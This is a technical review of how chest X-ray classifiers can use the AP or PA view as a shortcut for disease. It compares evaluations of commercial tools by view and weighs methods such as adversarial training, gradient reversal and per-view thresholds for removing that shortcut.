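Developers usually check a classifier for shortcuts by testing it at another hospital. That reveals cues specific to one hospital, but a shortcut based on the view still works wherever the view has the same link with disease. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier relying on such a cue might generalise well and still be of limited use to a doctor.

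Pneumothorax is a clear example. Doctors treat it by putting a drain in the chest, so many films labelled pneumothorax also show a drain. A classifier that detected drains would do well in any hospital that treats pneumothorax this way. But in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a drain yet.

The view can have the same effect. If the version of the worked example's classifier that adds 1 to AP scores is tested at a second hospital where the view has the same link with edema, its pooled AUC will again be 0.86. The developers could report that accuracy had held up on outside patients, but the AUC within each view will be 0.80 at both hospitals. The extra 0.06 comes from using the view as a sign of which patients could stand, which the doctor who ordered the film already knows.

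An external result can also look reassuring because its estimates are imprecise. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR, which they describe as an inpatient collection, on 259,361 films of outpatients at the veterans' health service in Boston. The AUC for edema was 0.832 on held-out MIMIC-CXR films and 0.794 on the veterans' films, and for effusion it was 0.894 and 0.920. The difference between the collections was statistically significant for only two of the 14 labels, support devices and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the tissues between the lungs).

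Chandrashekar and colleagues also compared the two collections view by view and found no significant difference. This is evidence that whatever the classifier detects within a view carries over between the two groups of patients. But the held-out MIMIC-CXR films came from only 293 patients, so the comparison could have missed moderate drops. It also does not show how much pairs of films from different views contribute to either pooled AUC. Measuring that requires the pooled and within-view AUCs from the same films.

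Measuring accuracy separately by view does not remove the other proxies for severity. AP films include patients sitting up and patients lying flat, and some show breathing tubes. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward films from emergency department films even when all the films were portable, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A classifier could use any of these cues to rank one AP film above another, and correct rankings made this way would raise the AUC within AP.

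The test also needs enough diseased films in each view. ChestX-ray14 has about 2,300 films with edema, but only about 280 of them are PA, or roughly 55 in each of five test folds. Pereira and colleagues found that sensitivity on PA films varied between folds with a standard deviation of 10 points.

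## How clinical AI tools perform on AP and PA films

The maker of a clinical AI tool usually sets the threshold at which it flags a film, so evaluations tend to report sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, often for all films together. Leads from the literature and a few searches turned up five evaluations of tools sold or built for clinical use. Two of them, from Denmark and Turkey, give results for each view. Two mix AP and PA films, and the fifth covers a system designed to accept only PA films. The search was not systematic and did not cover the clearance summaries of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or multicentre tests of pneumothorax tools, so more results by view may exist.

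### Four commercial tools in Danish hospitals

Plesner and colleagues ran four commercial tools on films of 2,040 adults, median age 72, from four Danish hospitals. The Radiological Society of North America summarises the results in a 2023 press release, *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray*. The tools looked for pneumothorax, effusion and airspace disease (shadowing in the lung from causes such as pneumonia or edema). Two thoracic radiologists who could see each patient's earlier and later imaging decided which films showed these findings, and a third settled disagreements.

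There were 476 AP films (23%) and 1,564 PA films. For each view, the release gives the number of films without each finding, and subtracting this from the view's total gives the number with the finding.

| Finding | AP films with it | PA films with it | Specificity on AP films compared with PA films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 158 (33%) | 235 (15%) | Lower |
| Effusion | 136 (29%) | 229 (15%) | Lower for two tools, no significant change for a third |
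| Pneumothorax | 10 (2%) | 68 (4%) | Lower |

The third tool's specificity for effusion did not differ significantly between AP and PA films at either of its two thresholds. The fourth tool does not assess AP films for effusion.

A shortcut could explain the result for airspace disease, which was more than twice as common on AP films. Suppose a tool has an AUC of 0.83 within each view, matching the lowest pooled AUC among the four tools, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width. If it raises its AP scores by the amount that the Danish base rates justify, its pooled AUC goes up only from 0.83 to 0.84, so the shortcut would be hard to detect from that figure. But a threshold that gives 85% specificity and 62% sensitivity on PA films would give 61% specificity and 86% sensitivity on AP films, causing false alarms in about two out of five bedside patients without the disease.

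Pneumothorax does not fit this explanation so well. It was half as common on AP films as on PA films in the Danish sample, and slightly less common on AP films in ChestX-ray14. A tool that followed base rates like these would give AP films lower pneumothorax scores and raise fewer false alarms on them, but the tools raised more. Pneumothorax may have been more common on AP films in their training data, for example if the data included many bedside films of patients with chest drains. A simpler explanation is that the appearance of AP films misled the tools. In one published example, all four tools mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax on an AP film of a 78-year-old man, taken after doctors placed a central venous catheter.

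The patients' other conditions could also account for much of the drop. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings*, specificity for airspace disease was 85% to 96% on films with no more than one finding and 27% to 69% on films with four or more. About 420 of the 1,647 films without airspace disease had four or more findings. A tool might have 50% specificity on those films and 90% on the rest, whatever the view. If those films made up half of the AP films without airspace disease and a fifth of the PA films, specificity would be 70% on AP films and 82% on PA films. These shares are assumed, but they are consistent with the published total of about 420, and they would produce a 12-point gap without any effect of the view itself.

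The radiologists' reports are only a partial check on the tools. Across all films, the false-positive rates for airspace disease were 13.7% to 36.9% for the tools and 11.6% for the reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging. But the radiologists also had side-on films, earlier images and clinical information, while the tools had only the frontal film. If the radiologists' performance dropped less on AP films, this extra information could be the reason, so the smaller drop would not show that the tools relied on the view.

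### Two commercial tools checked against CT

An evaluation needs sensitivity and specificity for each view to distinguish a tool's use of a shortcut from the effect of harder images. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) gives enough data to calculate both for effusion. It compares two tools, from vendor A and vendor B, on 1,707 films from a referral hospital in Ankara. Both tools have the European CE mark, and vendor B's also has FDA clearance. All 329 AP films (19%) were portable, a type the researchers associate with intensive care, emergency and postoperative units.

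Every patient also had a CT scan, which shows much that a plain film misses. For effusion, the scan had to be taken within two days of the film. Radiologists looked for each abnormality on the scan, then judged whether it was visible on the film. Only abnormalities visible on the film counted towards sensitivity, and a case was disease-free for an abnormality if the CT scan did not show it. The researchers counted abnormalities rather than films, so two separate effusions on one film counted twice.

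For airspace disease, specificity fell from 94.8% on PA films to 82.1% on AP films for vendor A, and from 94.4% to 86.1% for vendor B. The false-alarm rate was therefore about 3.4 times as high on AP films for vendor A and 2.5 times as high for vendor B. The airspace disease category combined edema, collapsed lung and consolidation, because the two products use different labels.

The effusion results are more informative. The published sensitivities, accuracies and error counts are consistent with 292 visible effusions among about 1,440 assessments on PA films (about 20%) and 190 among about 364 on AP films (about 52%). The specificities below are calculated from those counts. The middle column shows the AP results that would be expected from a tool that separated patients with and without effusions equally well in both views but raised its AP scores to match the higher base rate. It again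 assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Tool | PA films, observed | AP films, if only the scores shifted | AP films, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 86% sensitivity, 87% specificity | 96% sensitivity, 68% specificity | 83% sensitivity, 73% specificity |
| Vendor B | 72% sensitivity, 94% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 81% specificity | 45% sensitivity, 91% specificity |

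A shift in scores alone cannot explain either tool's results, because it would raise sensitivity on AP films. Vendor B's tool missed more than half of the visible effusions on AP films, so there is no sign that it treats the AP view as evidence of effusion. Both tools also separated the two groups less well on AP films. On the same assumption, each tool's AUC would be about 0.94 on PA films, and on AP films it would be about 0.86 for vendor A and 0.80 for vendor B.

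A shortcut could also be present alongside this loss. If AP films are harder to read, a tool without a shortcut should lose both sensitivity and specificity. Vendor A's tool lost mostly specificity, as would happen if AP films were harder to read and also received modestly higher scores. A threshold better suited to PA films would produce the same pattern. The two products did not provide comparable scores and adjustable thresholds, so the researchers could not measure AUC in each view or test these explanations directly.

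Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the poorer quality, magnification and positioning of bedside films. They say the same limits apply to human readers, but the study did not test this because it included no human readers in the comparison. Their CT data provide some indirect support. In patients with AP films, about 32% of the effusions seen on CT were not visible on the film, compared with 26% in patients with PA films. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it depends on effusion size as well as image quality.

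Posture may also affect results, because a tool could label the haze from an effusion on a supine film as lung opacity. That would count as a missed effusion and, if the lung was clear on CT, as a false positive for airspace disease. Vendor B's tool has an opacity label, but the researchers did not report how often it confused effusion with opacity.

The reference standard could also widen the gap between AP and PA films. The radiologists who judged whether an abnormality was visible already knew the CT result. The researchers acknowledge that such readers may mark faint findings as visible that nobody would notice from the film alone, which makes a tool's sensitivity look lower. If this happened more often with hazy effusions on AP films, part of the drop in sensitivity would come from the standard. It cannot explain the drop in specificity, because CT alone determined which cases were disease-free.

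The pooled results would mislead a hospital choosing between these products. Both tools had 85% accuracy for effusion on all films together, but vendor B's was more accurate on PA films (89.6% against 86.8%) and vendor A's on AP films (78.0% against 66.8%). Their overall accuracy was the same because about a fifth of the assessments came from AP films, the proportion at which the two differences cancel out. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues advise hospitals to consider their own mix of views. An outpatient clinic could reasonably choose differently from an intensive care unit.

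Neither study provides much evidence on how well tools detect pneumothorax on AP films. The Danish sample had 10 AP films with a pneumothorax, and the Ankara sample had 20 visible cases across AP and PA films combined. With so few cases, the sensitivity estimates could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low.

### Evaluations that mix the views

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* (Gobira, Moreira do Amaral and colleagues, 2025) tested ChestEye, one of the four products in the Danish study, at a public hospital in São Paulo. It included both AP and PA films but did not report results by view. Of the 1,470 patients, 1,457 were outpatients, so probably few of the films were AP. The reference standard was the radiologist's report, from which software extracted the findings.

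In São Paulo, ChestEye falsely reported consolidation in 45 of the 1,456 patients without it (3.1%). In Denmark, all four tools tested, including ChestEye, had false-positive rates of at least 13.7% for airspace disease, so ChestEye's rate was at least four times as high there. Airspace disease is a broader category than consolidation, the reference standards differed, and the software versions may have differed too. Even so, a hospital with many older patients could not rely on the specificity measured in São Paulo.

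Sensitivity was low in São Paulo, at 50% for consolidation (7 of 14 cases) and 25% for an enlarged heart (29 of 116). Fourteen cases of consolidation were too few for a useful comparison between views. A study of outpatients can measure how a tool performs on that group, but it would need many more patients to measure performance at the bedside.

Other evaluations also pool AP and PA results. Ridley's *AI may help improve sensitivity of ED chest x-ray reads* describes a study by Hwang and colleagues in which a commercial algorithm had an AUC of 0.95 on more than 1,000 films from a Seoul emergency department. As with any pooled figure, part of that AUC may come from ranking bedside patients above those who could stand.

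### One portable machine and one fixed unit

Hong and colleagues tested a commercial tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, on films from Seoul, with 189 upright PA films from one fixed Siemens unit and 60 supine AP films from one portable Carestream scanner. A radiologist set the reference standard using both the film and a CT scan. The main results combine the two views.

Even results by view would leave the effects of view, machine and posture mixed together. A simple formula for the score shows why:

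score = baseline + *v* × (AP) + *m* × (portable) + *s* × (supine)

Each term in brackets is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. All three are 0 for every PA film in the study and 1 for every AP film. The average difference between AP and PA scores is therefore *v* + *m* + *s*, and no calculation can recover the separate values. A total of 0.9 could come from 0.9 for the view and nothing for the others, 0.3 for each, or 1.5 for the view and −0.6 for posture. Adding more films of the same two kinds would make the total more precise but would not separate the three effects.

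The portable scanner and the fixed unit also came from different makers, so contrast and image processing changed with the view. The patients on the portable scanner were probably sicker as well. Comparing erect and supine AP films from the same scanner would vary posture while keeping the machine and view the same, and comparing erect AP films from fixed and portable machines would help to isolate the effect of the machine. Neither comparison would remove differences in illness unless the same patients had both films.

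The study was also small for a comparison by view. It had 87 films without a significant abnormality, and if 24% of these were AP, as in the full set, there were about 21. With that many films, the 95% confidence interval for a specificity of 70% would run from roughly 50% to 90%. The Ankara study was much larger but had a similar design problem, because it accepted only PA films and portable AP films. It could compare these two groups, but not portable AP films with AP films from a fixed unit.

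### Tools that accept only PA films

Developers can avoid part of the problem by having their systems reject AP films. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR*, describe a Vietnamese system that does this using three networks in sequence. The first estimates the probability that the image is a PA chest film. If the probability is 0.5 or lower, the system reports that the image is invalid and stops. Otherwise, a second network classifies the film as normal or abnormal, and a third then outlines the abnormalities.

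The developers trained the second network on 38,065 PA films, so view could not have served as a shortcut during training. If the first network works correctly, the films that the system scores will also all have the same view. Posture, machine and illness can still vary among PA films, but much less than between PA and AP films.

The first network had an F1 score of 0.980 on 4,192 validation images. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number:

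F1 = TP ÷ (TP + (FP + FN) ÷ 2)

TP is the number of PA films the network accepted, FP the number of other images it accepted, and FN the number of PA films it rejected. A score of 0.980 means FP and FN together came to about 4% of TP.

That figure may be a poor guide to performance on AP films. Nguyen and colleagues list side-view chest films and images of other body parts among the examples the network learned to reject, but they do not mention AP films. Telling a knee or a side view from a PA chest film is much easier than telling the two frontal views apart. Other networks have learned to distinguish AP from PA films almost perfectly, but their training data included AP films.

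For a bedbound patient, the system could therefore fail in two ways. If it rejects the AP film, the radiologist has to work without an automated reading. That is safe if staff know the limit, but a hospital that used the software to decide which films to read first would need another way to rank its bedside films. If it accepts the AP film, the second network scores a kind of image that was not in its training data. It could mistake a magnified heart or a shallow breath for disease without warning the hospital.

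Nguyen and colleagues tested the system for two months at Phu Tho General Hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. They compared its decisions with radiologists' reports for 6,285 examinations, of which 1,756 were reported as abnormal. The F1 score for detecting abnormal films fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at the hospital. They suggest that the images differed from the training images, or that the radiologists had clinical information the software lacked, and add that some reports may be wrong. AP films that the first network failed to reject could also have contributed, but they do not report how many films were rejected as invalid or check the views of those accepted.

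Other products exclude AP films for some findings or use a combination of films that bedbound patients seldom have. The Danish tool that does not look for effusion on AP films would have left out 136 of the 365 effusions in that study (37%), although it still checked those films for pneumothorax and airspace disease. Another tool, which identifies normal examinations, takes PA and lateral films as input, according to a flowchart published by RSNA.

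These restrictions make accuracy figures hard to compare. The Danish tool's results for effusion come only from patients with PA films, and one chart's caption warns against comparing them directly with the other tools' results. A product that reads only PA films can look more accurate than one that reads both views simply because it leaves out the patients whose films are hardest to interpret.

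## Methods that stop a model from using the view, and what they cost

The system described by Nguyen and colleagues rejects AP films, which prevents the view from acting as a shortcut but leaves bedbound patients without an automated reading. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to accept both views while keeping the view from affecting the disease score. Some methods change how the network trains, and others change its training films or its thresholds. Most of these methods reduce accuracy somewhat at the hospital that supplied the films.

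### How illness reaches the image

Janizek and colleagues started from a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects the next. It connects pneumonia to the film by two chains:

- **Through the lungs:** pneumonia → hazy patches in the lungs → film
- **Through the hospital:** pneumonia → symptoms → department → machine → view → film

A classifier receives only the film, and it can infer pneumonia from either the lungs or the view. The appearance of the lungs depends mostly on the disease, while the view depends on how staff allocate patients and machines. Janizek and colleagues wanted a score based only on the lungs.

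The diagram is one plausible account and leaves out factors such as frailty, which can put a patient in bed without any pneumonia. The approach is appealing in practice because it needs only a view label for each training film, and no films from the hospital where the classifier will be used.

### Adversarial training, step by step

The method trains two networks with opposing objectives. The classifier scores each film for 13 findings, and a small adversary network predicts the view from the pneumonia score alone, as in the score audit.

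1. Train the classifier in the usual way on CheXpert's frontal films.
2. Freeze the classifier and train the adversary for one pass through the films.
3. Train the adversary for another full pass, so that it predicts the view as well as the current scores allow.
4. Freeze the adversary and adjust the classifier once, on a single batch of films.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the adversary does no better than chance and the classifier still detects pneumonia well.

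In step 4, the classifier has this loss:

loss = −log(probability it gives the true label) + log(probability the adversary gives the true view)

Suppose the first term is 0.30. If the adversary gives the true view a probability of 0.9, the second term is −0.11 and the loss is 0.19. If the adversary gives it a probability of only 0.5, the second term is −0.69 and the loss is −0.39. The classifier therefore lowers its loss by making its scores less informative about the view, as long as the first term rises by less than the second term falls.

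The adversary gets a full pass for each step of the classifier because an outdated adversary is easy to evade. The classifier could reverse the difference between AP and PA scores, and the old adversary would then predict the wrong view even though the scores still revealed the correct one.

A weight on the second term sets how much accuracy to give up to make the score less dependent on the view. Janizek and colleagues used only a weight of 1, so their results show one point on that trade-off. After training, the adversary could not predict the view better than chance. The method constrains only the pneumonia score, so the other 12 scores may still depend on the view.

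The network still separated AP from PA films, but in a plot of its features, the direction that separated the views was now almost at right angles to the direction that separated diseased films from clear ones. The correlation between the two directions fell from 0.197 to 0.008.

### Matching, reweighting and the view as an input

Janizek and colleagues compared adversarial training with three simpler methods.

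**Matching** deletes films until the disease is equally common in AP and PA films. CheXpert's pneumonia rate is lower on AP films, so matching removed 77,117 AP films without pneumonia, which was 40% of all the films without pneumonia.

**Reweighting** keeps every film but changes how often training draws it:

weight = (share of all films with this label) ÷ (share of films in this view with this label)

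At CheXpert's rates, training draws an AP film with pneumonia about 1.1 times as often as before and a PA film with pneumonia about 0.6 times as often. It draws the other films about as often as before.

**Using the view as an input** means adding the recorded view to the network's features as one number. This is meant to let the network account for the view's effect through that number instead of inferring the view from the image. For films from the other hospital, the researchers set the number to its average. This adds the same amount to every film's score and so can't change their ranking, which means the AUC there depends only on the image features. However, the training doesn't prevent those features from also encoding the view.

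The table gives the pneumonia AUC on new Stanford patients and on MIMIC-CXR, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Method | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 ± 0.016 | 0.703 ± 0.016 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 ± 0.013 | 0.739 ± 0.001 |
| View as an input | 0.793 ± 0.008 | 0.715 ± 0.016 |
| Matching | 0.684 ± 0.036 | 0.689 ± 0.024 |
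| Reweighting | 0.685 ± 0.049 | 0.648 ± 0.038 |

Adversarial training lowered performance by 0.044 at Stanford and raised it by 0.036 on MIMIC-CXR. Adding the view as an input did not lower performance at Stanford, but its gain on MIMIC-CXR was smaller than the spread between runs. Matching and reweighting did worse than standard training on both collections. Matching discarded much of the data, which probably explains its result. Reweighting's poor result is odd because the weights are mild and no film is lost. Janizek and colleagues do not explain it, but the large spread between runs suggests unstable training.

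The loss of 0.044 is also larger than removing the view should cause. Under the earlier assumption of bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.747 within each view would gain only about 0.01 from the best possible use of the view at CheXpert's base rates. Some of the loss may be sampling error, which is about 0.03 for each AUC because the Stanford test set had only 100 pneumonia films. Adversarial training may also have made the classifier worse at recognising pneumonia itself.

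### What the gain on MIMIC-CXR could mean

Janizek and colleagues had no view labels for MIMIC-CXR, so they could not check the two views separately, and the gain may come entirely from comparisons between AP and PA films. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.74 within each view but raises its PA scores by the amount that CheXpert's base rates justify. In another dataset where half of the films are AP, its pooled AUC falls to about 0.73 if pneumonia is equally common in both views, and to about 0.71 if 60% of the films with pneumonia are AP. Removing the view's effect on the scores would restore the AUC to 0.74 without making the classifier any better at distinguishing bedside patients with pneumonia from those without it.

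That would still be a real improvement for a hospital that ranks all its films together. An intensive care unit would see no benefit.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the same method to make the pneumonia score independent of age, whose link with pneumonia they did not expect to differ at another hospital. The AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.695, against 0.703 for standard training. This makes it less likely that adversarial training improves external accuracy regardless of which variable it removes.

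### Gradient reversal with the disease labels supplied

Pereira and colleagues used gradient reversal to remove the view from the features instead of from one score. Training normally calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss (the gradient), then adjusts each weight to lower the loss. Gradient reversal flips the gradient's sign for one part of the loss, so that this part rises.

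1. The network turns a film into a list of features.
2. One classifier predicts the 14 disease labels from the features. Another predicts the view from the same features and the film's true disease labels.
3. Training adjusts the view classifier to predict the view better.
4. Training also sends the view classifier's correction back to the features with its sign reversed, at a tenth of the usual learning rate. The features become less useful for predicting the view, while the disease loss keeps them useful for disease.

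The view classifier needs the true labels because disease itself predicts the view. For example, most edema films in ChestX-ray14 are AP. Without the labels, the view classifier could use signs of edema to predict AP, and the reversed correction would then penalise the network for detecting edema. With the labels, the classifier can already predict that an edema film is probably AP, and the signs of edema add little. The reversal then removes only what the features reveal about the view beyond the labels. This method aims for same-label independence, whereas Janizek and colleagues aimed for overall independence.

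The AUC for predicting the view fell from 99% to 61%. The table shows the effect on the sensitivity gap between AP and PA films, in percentage points, and on the disease AUC for both views together.

| Label | Sensitivity gap before | Sensitivity gap after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 39.2 | 31.3 | 72.5% | 71.8% |
| Edema | 37.5 | 13.2 | 90.5% | 87.6% |
| Consolidation | 34.4 | 17.5 | 81.2% | 79.7% |
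| Fibrosis | 32.0 | 6.3 | 82.3% | 79.9% |
| Hernia | 27.6 | 3.2 | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| Pneumonia | 24.3 | 24.2 | 76.9% | 76.6% |
| Average of 14 labels | 18.2 | 9.7 | 84.6% | 83.7% |

The average gap halved, while AUC fell by less than one point. Part of that drop may have come only from removing the shortcut, which had raised the pooled AUC, but without AUCs by view from Pereira and colleagues, the real loss in performance is unknown.

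With the fairer classifier, sensitivity for edema rose from 52% to 69% on PA films but fell from 90% to 82% on AP films. Because most edema films are AP, sensitivity over all edema films fell from about 85% to 80%, so the classifier missed more edema in total, at least at the thresholds the researchers chose.

The pneumonia gap did not change, and Pereira and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that the view classifier receives all 14 labels. It can use them to predict that a film with pneumonia and consolidation is probably AP, so the method does not discourage the network from raising its pneumonia score when it detects consolidation. Consolidation and edema are more common on AP films, so AP films with pneumonia would still score higher than PA films with pneumonia. Pneumonia also appears on only 1.3% of the films, so it has little influence on training.

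Two features of the design probably make the method look better than it is. Each training run used the same held-out data to choose the final version of the network and to measure it. For the new method, the researchers chose the version with the best combination of high AUC and small gap, but for the ordinary network they chose the one with the lowest disease loss. The view classifier also trained with the disease labels but was tested without them, so a new classifier trained on the finished features might score above 61%. The score should not be expected to fall to 50%, though, because the diseases themselves are related to the view. Knowing only whether a film has any finding predicts the view with an AUC of about 0.56.

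Pereira and colleagues tested only on ChestX-ray14, so their work does not show whether the method improves accuracy at another hospital. They also note that the differences between the views may be smaller when the patient is half upright.

### Adding films redrawn in the other view

An image generator can balance the views by adding films, whereas matching deletes them. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* tested this with effusion classifiers that were each trained on both views. The researchers drew sets of 5,000 to 6,000 films from ChestX-ray14 in which effusion was more common on PA films, the reverse of the real link in that collection. They then added a copy of each film, redrawn in the other view, and trained again.

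To measure reliance on the view, they redrew the test films in the other view and counted how often the classifier's yes-or-no answer changed.

| Effusion rate in training, AP and PA | Answers changed, standard | Answers changed, redrawn films added | AUC, standard | AUC, redrawn films added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 17.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 0.841 | 0.852 |
| 3.8% and 39.7% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.816 | 0.819 |
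| 0.6% and 81.0% | 59.3% | 11.5% | 0.703 | 0.712 |

Training with the redrawn films kept reliance on the view low without lowering AUC. Duplicating the rare combinations worked much less well, and 47% of answers still changed under the strongest imbalance. That training set had only 31 AP films with effusion, and copying them adds no new examples of how effusion looks at the bedside. A generator can make such examples from the 664 PA films with effusion.

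The difference in AUC between AP and PA films did not reliably shrink. It went from 0.084 to 0.071 under the strongest imbalance and from 0.062 to 0.078 under the middle one, with both changes well within the spread between runs. This fits the idea that much of the difference comes from harder images or sicker patients, which removing a shortcut would not change.

The evidence depends on the quality of the generator. The researchers used one version to make the training films and another to make the test films, so that a classifier could not pass just by adapting to one generator's artifacts, but both versions were trained on ChestX-ray14. After the generator changed the view, a separate classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of the films. Some of the other 27% must be that classifier's own mistakes, but the generator may also add or remove fluid. If so, some of the changed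 answers were correct.

### Separate models and separate thresholds

A developer can also train one classifier on AP films and another on PA films, so that neither can use the view as a cue. To check its redrawn films, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* trained such pairs for effusion on three collections.

| Collection | AUC of the AP classifier | AUC of the PA classifier |
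|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| CheXpert | 0.928 | 0.911 |
| BRAX (Brazil) | 0.663 | 0.853 |

In ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, the classifier for the more common view performed better. This may be because of the method's main drawback, which is that each classifier has fewer films to learn from. In the student project by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, for example, splitting the data left only 3,905 AP examples. The two classifiers' scores are also not on a common scale, so a hospital would have to calibrate them before ranking all its patients in one list.

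Setting a separate threshold for each view requires no retraining. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.80 within each view but adds one standard deviation to every AP score, a single threshold midway between the levels that suit the two views gives 54% sensitivity and 86% specificity on PA films, and 86% sensitivity and 54% specificity on AP films. Setting each threshold to catch 80% of the diseased films in its view removes the effect of the added constant and gives 64% specificity in both views.

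*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) makes a related argument about patient groups, attributing the differences between them to their single shared threshold. The study sets that threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of diseased validation images, which gives an overall sensitivity of 80%. A hospital could apply the same rule within each view if it had enough diseased films from both, but many hospitals would not have enough AP films showing pneumothorax.

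Setting a separate threshold for each view would not remove every difference linked to illness. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) show this in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, using upright PA films from a university hospital in Munich. They compared inpatients with outpatients, with a radiologist's reading of 200 films from each group as the reference. They lowered the threshold until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would have meant flagging more than one additional percentage point of the films. The specificities below are calculated from their published sensitivities and accuracies for effusion.

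| Patients | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | Manufacturer's | 47% | 98% |
| Outpatients | Lowered | 87% | 69% |
| Inpatients | Manufacturer's | 76% | 89% |
| Inpatients | Lowered | 94% | 66% |

At the manufacturer's threshold, the classifier had higher sensitivity and lower specificity for inpatients than for outpatients, the same pattern that studies find between AP and PA films. The view cannot be the cause here because every film was PA. Inpatients may have had larger effusions and more conditions that resemble effusions. A hospital that wants equal sensitivity may therefore need different thresholds for different wards as well as different views. But lowering the threshold increased the share of outpatient films flagged from 11% to 44%.

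Measurements should take the view into account. *CARE-X* (2026), a model that reads films and writes about them, applies different cut-offs to AP and PA films for an enlarged heart and a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), because magnification affects both. Its developers compared using the model's own reading of the view with using the true label, to find out how much a mistaken view harms the diagnosis.

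### Whether to remove the view at all

Janizek et al. and Pereira et al. treat the view as something a classifier should ignore. The arguments against removing information about the view come largely from research on fairness between demographic groups, but the same mathematics applies to AP and PA patients.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that if a model's internal features have the same distribution in two groups with different base rates, its accuracy is limited. If a tool flags the same share of AP and PA films, its error rates in the two views must add up to at least the difference between the base rates. This difference is about 2 percentage points for pneumonia in CheXpert, but 61 points for Covid-19 in the Korean films.

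Conditioning on the label, as Pereira and colleagues do, avoids this ceiling but creates a problem of calibration, as *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out. A calibrated score of 20% means that 20 of 100 such patients have the disease. In ChestX-ray14, edema is on 4.5% of AP films and 0.4% of PA films. Suppose the lungs on a film show signs that are five times as common with edema as without it:

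odds of disease = odds for that view × strength of the evidence in the lungs

For an AP film, the odds are 0.047 × 5 = 0.24, a probability of 19%. For a PA film, they are 0.004 × 5 = 0.02, a probability of 2%. A score that ignores the view must be the same for both patients, about 10%, which is too low for the AP patient and far too high for the PA patient.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* raises a further objection about disease in general, which is that severity differs within a label. Forcing diseased AP and PA films to have the same distribution of features would treat different amounts of fluid as equal, and so discard evidence visible in the lungs that doctors would want to keep.

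The argument for removing the view is that its link to disease can change when a classifier is used elsewhere. The 4.5% and 0.4% come from one American hospital, and they may mix real differences between patients with differences in how radiologists report each view, as Yayan warns. A classifier that has learned these rates will be miscalibrated wherever they differ, and in CheXpert the link between view and pneumonia is reversed. Invariance also need not lower accuracy. *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification* (2025) trained chest classifiers to be invariant across groups of patients and found that they consistently beat ordinary versions of the same networks. But the groups in its best results were men and women, whose base rates are often similar, so ignoring sex probably discarded less useful information than ignoring the view would.

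Which argument is stronger depends on how the hospital uses the tool. A radiologist who reads a film alongside the tool already knows the view, the ward and usually the history, and needs the tool to report only the evidence in the lungs, because otherwise the view counts twice. In the edema example, a tool that used the view would report 19% for the AP patient. A radiologist who took that figure as evidence from the lungs alone and then raised it because the patient was in bed would end up at about 35%.

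Using the view is easier to justify in a tool that sorts a hospital's whole queue without a reader, because bedside patients are more likely to have edema. The tool can take the view from the image file instead of leaving the network to infer it. The hospital can then replace the base rates in the formula with its own and update them when its patients change. This works only if the image score does not already depend on the view, so a developer may need to remove the view's influence from that score before adding the view back.

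When a tool clears normal films without a radiologist, the danger is that it will score a PA film too low. Using the view may reduce total errors but miss disease in patients who were well enough to stand, as the 52% sensitivity for edema on PA films suggests. Removing the view or setting separate thresholds is safer for such a tool. In an intensive care unit, the tool needs to rank AP films well against one another, and no study of removing the view reports an improvement in that.
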